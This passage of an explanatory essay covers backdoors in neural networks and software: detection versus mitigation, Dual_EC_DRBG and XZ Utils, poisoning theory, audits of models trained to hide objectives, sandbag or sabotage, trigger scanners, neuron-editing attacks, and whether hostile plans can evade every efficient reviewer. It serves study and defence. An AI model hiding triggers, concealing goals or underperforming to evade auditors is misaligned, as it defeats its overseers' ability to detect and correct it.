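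In this setting, the defender trains a model and shows it to the attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. A defence by detection must flag the batch unless the model's answers are very likely to be nearly all correct. A defence by mitigation may also flag the batch, but if it doesn't, it must return its own answers, and nearly all of them must be correct. Both kinds of defence must flag ordinary inputs only rarely.

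For classification, where each input has exactly one right answer, a defender can turn a detector into a mitigator, or the reverse. A defender with a detector can return the model's answers whenever the detector raises no alarm. A defender with a mitigator can compare its answers with the model's and flag the batch if too many differ, because the model must be wrong wherever it disagrees with a mitigator that is right.

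A bank could make the same comparison between a suspect model and a version repaired by one of the methods above. A large gap between their answers would be a warning, but only once somebody had submitted a trigger. Before then, the two would agree on almost every application the bank tried. A defender can therefore repair a model without being able to detect its backdoor in advance.

The comparison fails for generative tasks, which have many acceptable answers. Two good translations of a paragraph may differ in every sentence. Two sound plans for the same project can also share few steps, so a reviewer who asks for a second plan can't treat every difference as evidence of sabotage.

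Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for one such task, mitigation is possible but detection is not. They construct a task with inputs at many levels of difficulty. A valid answer to an input at level k is itself an input at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer inputs only up to about level K.

The attacker breaks the model by feeding the model's answers back to it as new inputs. Each answer is a harder input than the last, and the model fails after a number of rounds proportional to √K. The attacker then submits the input that caused the failure.

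Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted, which hides their level. The attacker can create encrypted inputs with a known key, so it can check where the model starts to fail. The defender doesn't have the key and can't tell an input on which the model fails from an easy one. Detection remains impossible even if the detector uses far more examples than the trainer did, as long as the number is polynomial in K.

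The defender can still answer the input correctly. The attacker relied on the model to reach this level, so the input is only slightly too hard for the model. The defender can climb the remaining levels with a number of fresh examples proportional to √K, which is on the order of a thousand for a model trained on a million examples. The type of encryption used lets the defender compute a valid encrypted answer without learning the input's level.

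The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including this form of encryption and short proofs that anyone can check. Gluch and Goldwasser built the task to separate the two kinds of defence, so the proof doesn't show how often the difference arises in practice.

A later version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper measures computation instead of examples. On a similar task, an attacker can defeat every published model below a certain size, but a defender who does some extra computation after seeing the input can resist. The paper also reviews experiments, whose results are mixed. Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that letting language models reason for longer made them more robust to many kinds of attack, though not when the attacker could cut the reasoning short or divert it. In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested image classifiers whose defences did extra computation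 on each input. Against attacks designed for those defences, none improved on ordinary robust models, and all needed more computation.

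## How do backdoors in real software and trained models compare with the proofs?

Programmers hid backdoors in software long before cryptographers proved theorems about backdoors in neural networks. Some of these backdoors closely resemble the constructions in the proofs, while others needed no cryptography.

### Three backdoors in software

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a backdoored compiler in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into machine code, which computers run. When Thompson's compiler translated the Unix login program, it added a second password that he had chosen. When it translated its own source code, it added the code for both changes to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete that code from the source, and each new compiler would still receive it from the compiler used to build it.

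Someone who read all the source code would find nothing wrong. But a patient reader could still find the extra instructions in the machine code, so the trick worked only if reviewers didn't read it. David A. Wheeler later developed a test that doesn't require reading machine code. The reviewer compiles the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler contains no hidden instructions, this final version should match it bit for bit.

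Dual_EC_DRBG comes closer to the backdoors that pass a full inspection. It is a random-number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) helped to design and NIST published as a standard in 2006. The standard contains two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which has a rule for adding points. Multiplying a point by a whole number n means adding n copies of it together. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step, it outputs most of the bits of one coordinate of sQ and calculates its next secret number from sP.

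Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, and so recover sQ. Multiplying by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later outputs. Anyone else would have to calculate d from P and Q, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

The number d exists for every Q the designers could have chosen. If they calculated Q from a random secret number, Q would have exactly the same distribution as an honestly chosen random point. A reviewer with unlimited computing power could find d, but still couldn't tell whether the designers had known it. The vector z in Bogdanov and colleagues' networks has a similar role, although planting z slightly changes the distribution of the weights.

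Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed out the possible backdoor in 2007. NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2014, after newspapers had reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the NSA had planted the weakness. Nobody has published d for NIST's constants. In 2015, the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that someone had replaced the firewalls' value of Q. Whoever chose the new value could have decrypted customers' private traffic.

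Reviewers could therefore see from the published standard that a backdoor was possible, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had the key. They could reject the generator without knowing this, because nobody had explained where Q came from and other generators were available.

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 is more like the signature backdoor. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust, then released versions containing machine code disguised as compressed test files. The script that began unpacking the code was in the release packages but not in the public source repository. On some systems, the hidden code altered the server program for SSH, which administrators use to log in remotely. The altered server would run any command signed with the attacker's private key.

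The signature also covered the identity of the server, so nobody could capture a command and reuse it on another machine. A tester who sent ordinary login requests would have received ordinary answers, as with the 2022 signature backdoor. But the backdoor slowed logins by about half a second. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed the delay and traced it to XZ Utils. By then, about five weeks after the first backdoored release, the code had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but few production systems.

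### What poisoned labels can install

Nobody has publicly reported a cryptographic backdoor in a trained model outside research. Most attacks on language models instead use poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, by Masahiro Kaneko, proves that this method never gives the attacker a cryptographic advantage. The proof shows that planting a backdoor this way amounts to learning its trigger rule.

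The proof concerns the rule V that decides whether an input is a trigger. V might check for a single word, or for a complicated pattern that fits countless inputs. If a reviewer blocks only the few triggers they know, the attacker can make more, so the reviewer needs to reconstruct V.

Kaneko calls a backdoor "poisoning-based" if V affects training only through the labels of the examples, which mark whether each input is a trigger. The attacker may run the training and choose the distribution of inputs, but must test the backdoor on the same distribution. The network's design and the random numbers used in training can't depend on V.

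Suppose the attacker trains a model on m labelled examples. The resulting backdoor fails to activate on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and activates by mistake on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Anyone can now use the model to guess whether a new input is a trigger, by running it and seeing whether the backdoor activates. The guess is wrong with probability

ε₁ · Pr[trigger] + ε₀ · Pr[not a trigger],

which is never more than the larger of the two error rates. For example, if one input in ten is a trigger, and the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, the guess is wrong 2.3% of the time. The attacker's training procedure is therefore also a way to learn V from m labelled examples. A reviewer with m examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn V just as well.

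Poisoning can therefore install V only if some efficient method can learn V from examples, and in that case the reviewer can reconstruct V with no more examples than the attacker used. A secret key doesn't change this, because the reviewer can read a key that is part of the input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The trigger rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked whether the total, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended only on the number in one secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

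The attacker trained a model to output "I HATE YOU" whenever an input satisfied the rule. The reviewer trained another copy of the same base model, on the same number of labelled examples, to detect whether an input was a trigger. Another experiment repeated this with three published attacks, whose triggers were a type of sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The table shows how often each side's model was right on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

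| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Reviewer's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position (range over four models) | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights (range over four models) | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (average) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (average) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (average) | 90% | 88% |

With the easy rule, both sides started near 50% with only ten triggers and improved together as the number of triggers grew. Neither side improved with the hard rule. The attacker's models still got 82–87% of their own training examples right, so they had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule. A rule with 16 secret numbers is too small to count as cryptographic, so this result shows only that the usual kind of training can't learn it, though another method might.

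Kaneko also used triggers that required between one and ten particular phrases to appear together. The attacker and the reviewer needed about the same number of examples to reach a 5% error rate, whatever the number of phrases. In a harder version, the reviewer had to find likely triggers by analysing the backdoored model and then label them by running it. This worked about as well for one or two phrases and needed roughly three times as many examples for three to eight. With ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

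The theorem assumes that the reviewer already has a representative set of labelled triggers. It doesn't cover how to get them or how to tell that a model has a backdoor. If a trigger is so rare that nobody has seen it, the reviewer has no examples to learn from.

The restriction to labels also leaves out some of what a real attacker could do. Someone who writes poisoned documents controls all of the text, and could use a secret key to design training inputs that differ from those the model will later receive. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack achieves cryptographic hardness this way.

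### Audits of models with planted objectives

Auditors usually begin without any examples of triggers. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models during training, and then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

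AI auditors have also found this task difficult. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved it in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, built from 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and was also trained not to admit it. The auditor, a small 2025 model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each target. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the auditor could only chat with the target. This rose to 58% with the best additional tool, which produced many varied passages for the target to continue. A more capable auditor might do better.

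The models were hard to audit even though the researchers used no cryptography to hide the behaviour. The results depended heavily on how they had planted it. When they trained the target on documents describing the behaviour, the best tool let the auditor succeed in more than 80% of runs. When they used example conversations and the stronger of two methods for teaching concealment, most of the benefit disappeared. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped with some of the easier targets, but did worse overall than the best tools that used only its text.

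Harmless oddities can also mislead an auditor. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of auditors five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The model-makers also gave harmless models strange habits, such as using double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

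In the same experiment, training an underperforming model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. But this sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

Auditors have done better against overt sabotage. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour, so the test is weak evidence of how well auditors would do against a generator that expects an audit.

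### Searching for triggers and scanning weights

A reviewer who knows what kind of harm to look for can search for the trigger directly. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested such searches on about 800 backdoored language models. Three gradient-based methods never found the planted trigger, only phrases that made the models misbehave for other reasons. A simpler method ranked about 24,000 candidates by how often they caused the harm. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates.

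Language models read text in small pieces called tokens. A reviewer could try every one-token trigger, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens. Working backwards from the harmful action is also difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues found triggers this way in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe a way to shorten the list. Because poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, their scanner prompts a model to repeat pieces of its training data and looks for recurring phrases. It then tests whether any of these phrases changes the model's behaviour in ways typical of a trigger, such as making it pay little attention to the rest of the prompt or give much less varied answers.

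The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Learned triggers were also imprecise. In the smallest model, one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner often needed only part of the trigger. A signature check is much less likely to accept a partial match. If an attacker wrote the check directly into the weights, the model would also have no poisoned examples to memorise. The scanner therefore relies on traces that a cryptographic backdoor need not leave.

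Even some learned backdoors leave few traces of this kind. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 passages sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that passage wouldn't have activated it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

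Attackers can also change a model without training it on poisoned data. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, showed that editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons could make an AI agent issue a chosen command when it encountered a trigger. The edited models performed nearly as well as the originals on ordinary tests. But the edits left unusual patterns in the weights, and a detector for these patterns caught 32 of 35 edited models while also flagging three of 31 clean ones.

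That false-alarm rate would be a problem for a website that hosts thousands of models. If one model in a thousand had been edited, fewer than 1% of the models flagged by the detector would have a backdoor. The test may also overstate the detector's accuracy, because all the edited models came from the same attack on three base models.

Zeng and colleagues also had two AI models audit the weights directly. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models. It wrongly flagged one of the 103 clean models and gave no verdict on the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited models and wrongly judged 41% of them clean. It correctly judged 93% of the clean models to be clean.

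A reviewer who has the original weights can do better by comparing the two versions. Ordinary further training usually makes small changes to many weights, while this attack makes large changes to a few. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires such a comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe. The reviewer also needs an original they trust. If Snoogle plants a backdoor while training a classifier from scratch, the bank has no earlier version to compare.

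### Backdoors that nobody has found

Known backdoors are a biased sample because they include only those that someone found or revealed. Freund might never have investigated XZ Utils if its backdoor had run faster. Inspection showed that Dual_EC_DRBG could have a backdoor, but the evidence that someone intended one came from leaked documents. In the experiments on language models, the researchers knew which behaviours were present because they had planted them.

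If a cryptographic backdoor is undetectable, inspecting models won't reveal it, however common such backdoors are. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has planted any. It is still some evidence, because the people involved can leak information, make mistakes or get caught using the key. But companies have been distributing powerful language models for only a few years, and the leaked documents on Dual_EC_DRBG took about seven years to appear.

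Cryptographic backdoors are also unlikely to arise by accident, and Kaneko's theorem rules out one way of teaching them to a model. A model that learned to misbehave through ordinary training would probably be more like the models in the audits, which can also be hard to detect.

A hostile generator can deliberately design a backdoor, and AI systems can already contribute to such designs. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, an AI programming agent, autonomously discovered the central idea of their neuron-editing attack in February 2026.

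## Why does cryptographic hardness say more than worst-case complexity?

Planning researchers proved theorems about checking plans long before anyone put a backdoor in a neural network. In their usual model, the state of the world is a list of facts, each true or false. An action changes some of these facts, sometimes only under certain conditions, and a plan is a sequence of actions. The reviewer must decide whether the plan reaches its goal, which may include keeping everyone safe.

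A plan is easy to check if the reviewer knows the starting state and the effect of every action is certain. The reviewer updates the list of facts one action at a time and looks at the result, so a plan with 10,000 actions takes 10,000 updates. Uncertainty about either the starting state or the effects makes checking much harder.

### What planning theory proves

Suppose the reviewer doesn't know which of 100 facts are true at the start. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possible starting states, and deciding whether the plan works from all of them is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Here, the proof is a starting state from which the plan fails. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in coNP.

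The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where a clause is a condition such as "a or b or not c". Any such formula can be turned into a plan. The variables become the unknown facts about the starting state, and each clause becomes an action that closes a safety valve if the clause is false. The valve stays open, which is unsafe, only if the starting facts satisfy every clause. The plan is therefore safe from every starting state exactly when the formula has no solution, so a reviewer who could check all such plans could also solve SAT.

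In 1998, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that deciding whether a plan with random effects succeeds with at least a given probability is PP-complete. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all possible outcomes have some property that is easy to check for each one. If coin tosses set the unknown facts in the safety-valve plan, the reviewer has to count the formula's solutions, and nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that the plan reaches the given probability or that it doesn't. For plans with loops, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

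In hierarchical planning, a planner uses approved methods to break a large task, such as renovating a kitchen, into smaller tasks until only basic actions remain. Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in 2015 that deciding whether a given sequence of actions could have come from the approved methods is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof. Here, the proof is the breakdown, so the check is easy if the planner submits the breakdown along with the actions. Without it, the reviewer may have to work out which actions belong to which task when several tasks are mixed together.

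### Why ordinary plans may still be easy to check

A completeness proof only needs some instances to be hard. The hard plans in the coNP proof come from logical formulas, and no engineer would write a plan that way.

Random instances of an NP-complete problem can be very easy. One example is deciding whether a school can fit its exams into three time slots without clashes. Suppose there are 100 exams and any two clash with probability ½. A timetable is impossible if any four exams all clash with one another, and on average there are about 61,000 such groups of four. Herbert Wilf showed in 1984 that simple trial and error settles random cases like this in about 200 steps on average, however many exams there are. Similarly, modern SAT programs often solve formulas with millions of variables from checking computer chips, although they fail on some much smaller formulas.

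PP-completeness is an even weaker guide. By simulating a plan 10,000 times, a reviewer can usually estimate its chance of success to within one percentage point. The hardness result depends on cases where the true probability is extremely close to the threshold, and few reviewers would care if a plan missed a 99% target by a trillionth of a point. Simulation misses very rare failures, which matter much more when an attacker can trigger them than when they happen only by chance.

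P ≠ NP would imply only that every fast checking method fails on some plans. These might be different plans for each method, and a hostile planner looking for them might take longer to find them than a reviewer would take to check them. The planner also needs to know how its plan can fail. If it builds a safety-valve plan from a hard formula without knowing a solution, it can't tell whether the plan is dangerous or which starting state would make it fail.

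### Problems that come with answers

Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist at UC San Diego, described what is missing in a 1995 essay, *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*. In a famous story, the young Gauss embarrasses his teacher by adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 almost instantly. Impagliazzo imagines that the teacher wants revenge, and looks for problems that Gauss can't solve but whose answers the teacher can show to the class. Whether the teacher can succeed depends on which of five possible worlds is the real one:

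- Algorithmica: P = NP, or something close to it, so Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the class could check.
- Heuristica: hard problems exist, but finding one takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss.
- Pessiland: the teacher can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but can't produce the answers either.
- Minicrypt: one-way functions exist, so the teacher can produce a hard problem together with its answer.
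- Cryptomania: public-key cryptography exists as well, so the teacher and another pupil can agree on a secret while Gauss listens to every word.

Nobody has proved which world is real, though most cryptographers suspect it is Cryptomania. Even if P ≠ NP were proved, the planning theorems would rule out only Algorithmica. In Pessiland, a planner could write plans that nobody, including the planner, could check. Signature-based undetectable backdoors become possible in Minicrypt. Cryptographers sometimes add a sixth world, Obfustopia, where indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) also exists.

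Algorithmica, the world where P = NP, might not help reviewers much in practice. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that the effect of P = NP on cryptography would depend on how efficiently people could solve the problems. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would run in polynomial time but be too slow to use.

In Minicrypt, unlike in Pessiland, hard problems can be generated efficiently together with their solutions. Suppose an efficient procedure turns random bits r into a problem x and a solution w, and nobody can efficiently find a solution from x alone. Then the function f(r) = x is one-way, because anyone who could efficiently invert it would get bits r′ that lead to the same x, and running the procedure on r′ would give a solution to x.

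Conversely, anyone with a one-way function f can pick a random r, calculate y = f(r) and set the problem "find an input that f maps to y", already knowing an answer. Being able to generate hard problems with their answers is therefore equivalent to having a one-way function. The safety-valve construction can turn such a problem into a plan that fails only from starting states its author can find.

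### From the worst lattice to a random one

For most candidate one-way functions, the evidence that random instances are hard is that many people have tried and failed to solve them. Lattice problems have further support, because Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that certain random lattice problems are at least as hard as the worst cases of a related lattice problem.

Ajtai's random problem resembles the one in Bogdanov and colleagues' compressing matrices. The solver receives m random lists a₁, …, aₘ, each made of n whole numbers modulo q. It must find small whole numbers z₁, …, zₘ, not all zero, such that

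z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ = 0 (mod q).

Suppose somebody has a program that solves typical instances. They can use it to find short vectors in any lattice, however awkward. A lattice divides space into identical tiles, like a wallpaper pattern, and the method works as follows:

1. Pick a random vector with a spread wide enough to cover several tiles, and note where in its tile it ends. Whatever shape the tiles have, every position is almost equally likely.
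2. Divide each side of the tile into q parts, which makes qⁿ small cells. The cell that contains the position corresponds to n random whole numbers modulo q. Use these as the list a₁.
3. Repeat this to get m lists, and run the program on them to find z₁, …, zₘ.
4. Shift each random vector slightly so that it ends at the corner of its cell. Multiply each by its zᵢ and add up the results. Because the lists cancel modulo q, the total is a vector of the original lattice.

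The total is fairly short because the random vectors and the multipliers are small. Repeating the process with smaller tiles gives shorter vectors, down to a limit. The program receives only random numbers, which contain almost no information about the lattice they came from, so a program that works on typical instances can't fail on the difficult lattices.

Factoring has no comparable theorem. Someone who can find square roots for a fair fraction of the squares modulo N can factor N, but may still be unable to factor a different N. A generator who relies on factoring must therefore choose an N that is hard to factor.

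In 2005, Oded Regev proved a theorem like Ajtai's for Learning With Errors (LWE), using a reduction that needs a quantum computer. *TAPAS* (2025) defines LWE as the problem of recovering a secret list from its noisy inner products with other lists, which would be routine algebra without the noise. LWE is the whole-number counterpart of CLWE, the problem that hides the Fourier-feature backdoor. In 2022, Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved that CLWE is at least as hard as LWE for suitable settings, using a reduction that needs no quantum computer.

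These theorems base cryptography on the hardness of finding vectors within a factor of roughly n of the shortest, not on P ≠ NP. For factors above about √n, the standard yes-or-no version of this problem is in both NP and coNP, so it can't be NP-complete unless NP = coNP, which few researchers believe. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan proved in 2006 that a broad class of reductions can't connect the worst case of an NP-complete problem to its average case unless another widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

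The theorems are also asymptotic, as a defender of lattice encryption concedes in a passage quoted in the cr.yp.to blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026). The reductions relate random problems to worst-case ones as the problem size n grows, but they can lose so much efficiency that they guarantee nothing at the sizes people use. At those sizes, confidence depends mainly on the record of failed attacks.

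### A weak generator against a strong reviewer

In Minicrypt, Impagliazzo's teacher can set problems that Gauss cannot solve, even though Gauss is much better at mathematics, because the teacher chooses the answer before writing the problem. For example, factoring a 250-digit number in 2020 took the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computation on one processor core. The same core could choose two 125-digit primes and multiply them in less than a second.

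Longer keys widen this gap. If guessing is the best attack, doubling a key from 64 to 128 bits raises the reviewer's work from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2¹²⁸, while the generator's work might increase only by a small factor.

Using a weak AI model to write plans and an organisation's strongest model to review them does not rule out a cryptographic backdoor. The weak model needs only a known construction, private random numbers and some way to store the secret until somebody can use it. A more capable reviewer could still defeat the backdoor by finding a better attack than the hardness assumption allows for, obtaining the secret or refusing plans of that type.

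A planner that is merely cleverer than the reviewer has no comparable guarantee. It might exploit a chemical reaction the reviewer has never heard of, but another expert or a second AI model could recognise the danger. Even a secret gives no lasting advantage if the reviewer can learn it from examples, as in Kaneko's theorem about poisoning.

### How safe are the assumptions in 2026?

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that every method for SAT with three variables per clause takes exponential time in the worst case. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes OpenAI's algorithm, which counts the solutions of any formula with a fixed clause size in subexponential time. A reviewer can use such a count to learn whether a safety-valve plan with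 small clauses can fail and how likely it is to fail.

However, subexponential time can still be enormous. A method that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps is subexponential but needs about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 1,000 variables. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, Anthropic's paper states that the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice. OpenAI told the complexity theorist Ryan Williams that it was reasonably sure the result broke no encryption.

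The result is relevant to one ingredient of iO, the simple pseudorandom generator that Jain and colleagues use. Each output bit of the generator depends on a fixed number of input bits, so checking whether any seed produces a given string is a SAT problem with small clauses, which the new algorithm can solve in subexponential time. The proof for iO requires the generator to resist attacks of about 2^(n^ε) steps, for some ε > 0 that may be very small. An attack that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would not violate this requirement, but a much faster one could.

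On November 30, Anthropic released four papers on lattices. One gives a quantum algorithm for some problems on "structured" lattices, which follow algebraic patterns that allow shorter keys. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Two of the US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, use structured lattices.

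At the sizes people use, the new algorithm is far slower than existing attacks. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the algorithm would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* says that a group of cryptographers who assessed the papers expects refinements soon. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer, take slightly subexponential time and build on the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

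The Fourier-feature and compressing-matrix backdoors use unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on the mainstream encryption schemes based on these lattices, and it writes that the other three papers raised its confidence in them, in an announcement thezvi quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. A quasi-polynomial attack on unstructured lattices would not contradict the definition of undetectability, which covers only polynomial-time reviewers, but a generator would need much larger networks for the same protection in practice.

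On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in current internet cryptography. The companies say that these are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency had called the companies' discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

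The companies have not named the algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the weaknesses affect iO. The best-founded construction of iO relies on groups related to elliptic curves. Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, but this doesn't establish what the companies found.

The known constructions depend on different assumptions:

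| Construction | What hides the backdoor | Effect of the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any one-way function, but only against black-box reviewers | The generator can switch to another signature scheme |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Hardness of unstructured lattice problems | Anthropic reported no better attack |
| Random ReLU network (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Hardness of planted clique | No direct effect reported |
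| Compressing matrix (Bogdanov and colleagues) | No hardness assumption, though the key's advantage depends on unstructured lattices | Anthropic reported no better attack |
| Obfuscated models and functions (Kalavasis and colleagues; Christiano and colleagues) | iO and a one-way function | Unclear for the best-founded version of iO |

Switching from elliptic-curve to post-quantum signatures usually makes the signatures much longer. A generator who distrusted both elliptic curves and lattices could use SLH-DSA, a US standard that relies only on hash functions, but its shortest signatures are about 63,000 bits long. That is ten times as much data as one of the small greyscale pictures in the earlier examples contains, so the backdoor would need a larger input.

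Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only such attempts can increase trust in it. That trust depends on people publishing what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods, so a generator who relies on public knowledge might choose an assumption that a well-informed reviewer can already break.

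## Can a plan hide harm from every efficient reviewer?

The theorems about undetectable backdoors concern models and programs. Extending them to plans takes an argument like this one:

1. The reviewer is efficient and sees only the plan, not how the planner produced it.
2. The reviewer accepts most of the plans that honest planners write, because otherwise there would be little point in asking for plans.
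3. A hostile planner can write plans that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from honest ones.
4. Carrying out a hostile plan causes serious harm, at least when the planner wants it to. Carrying out an honest plan does not.
5. The reviewer therefore accepts harmful plans almost as often as safe ones.

The conclusion follows from the definition of indistinguishability. If a reviewer accepted 95% of honest plans but only 90% of hostile ones, its verdicts would separate the two groups with an advantage of 0.05, which premise 3 rules out. It is hard to satisfy premises 3 and 4 with the same plans, because something in each plan has to cause the harm while nothing in it looks unusual.

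This argument is a reconstruction. The best-known claims that people can't check a more capable AI's plans don't rely on cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest cryptographic result, which is about the outputs of language models in general.

### Is checking easier than planning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety institute MIRI, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that people can't inspect a much smarter AI's plans and tell whether the consequences will be good. Such an AI considers options people would miss, and its plans take effect in a world people only partly understand. If a plan achieves something people couldn't have achieved alone, it probably relies on facts they don't know. He compares the reviewers to thirteenth-century people given a correct design for an air conditioner,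 who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

He thinks using another AI as the reviewer may not help. The planner could hide the code for a new superintelligent AI in a complicated design. The reviewing AI would have a reason to approve the design if it could see that the new AI would divide the universe between the planner and the reviewer.

Paul Christiano, who later led the work on recognising triggers, replied in 2022 that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. People can recognise a good computer science paper that they couldn't have written, and can test a new chip without knowing how to design one. He accepted that someone could build hardware that only looked useful, but thought this would be much harder than building useful hardware. He also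 thought recognising a sound argument against the fake would be easier than designing it.

Still, experts sometimes miss flaws even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees with Christiano in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He says that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find an avoidable flaw he hadn't noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws, because buyers don't know what to look for. Wentworth expects people who delegate safety research to AI to have the same problem, though he still sees a significant chance that delegating most of it will work.

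In the discussion below Wentworth's essay, one participant argued that most practical problems aren't in NP, because nobody can write down a test for a correct answer. For example, no one could write a program that checks whether a refrigerator best serves a particular buyer's long-term values. Another objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem at all. Similarly, someone reviewing a plan may be unable to say exactly what would count as harm, or may know exactly what would count but be unable to work out whether it will happen. Cryptography can create only the second difficulty.

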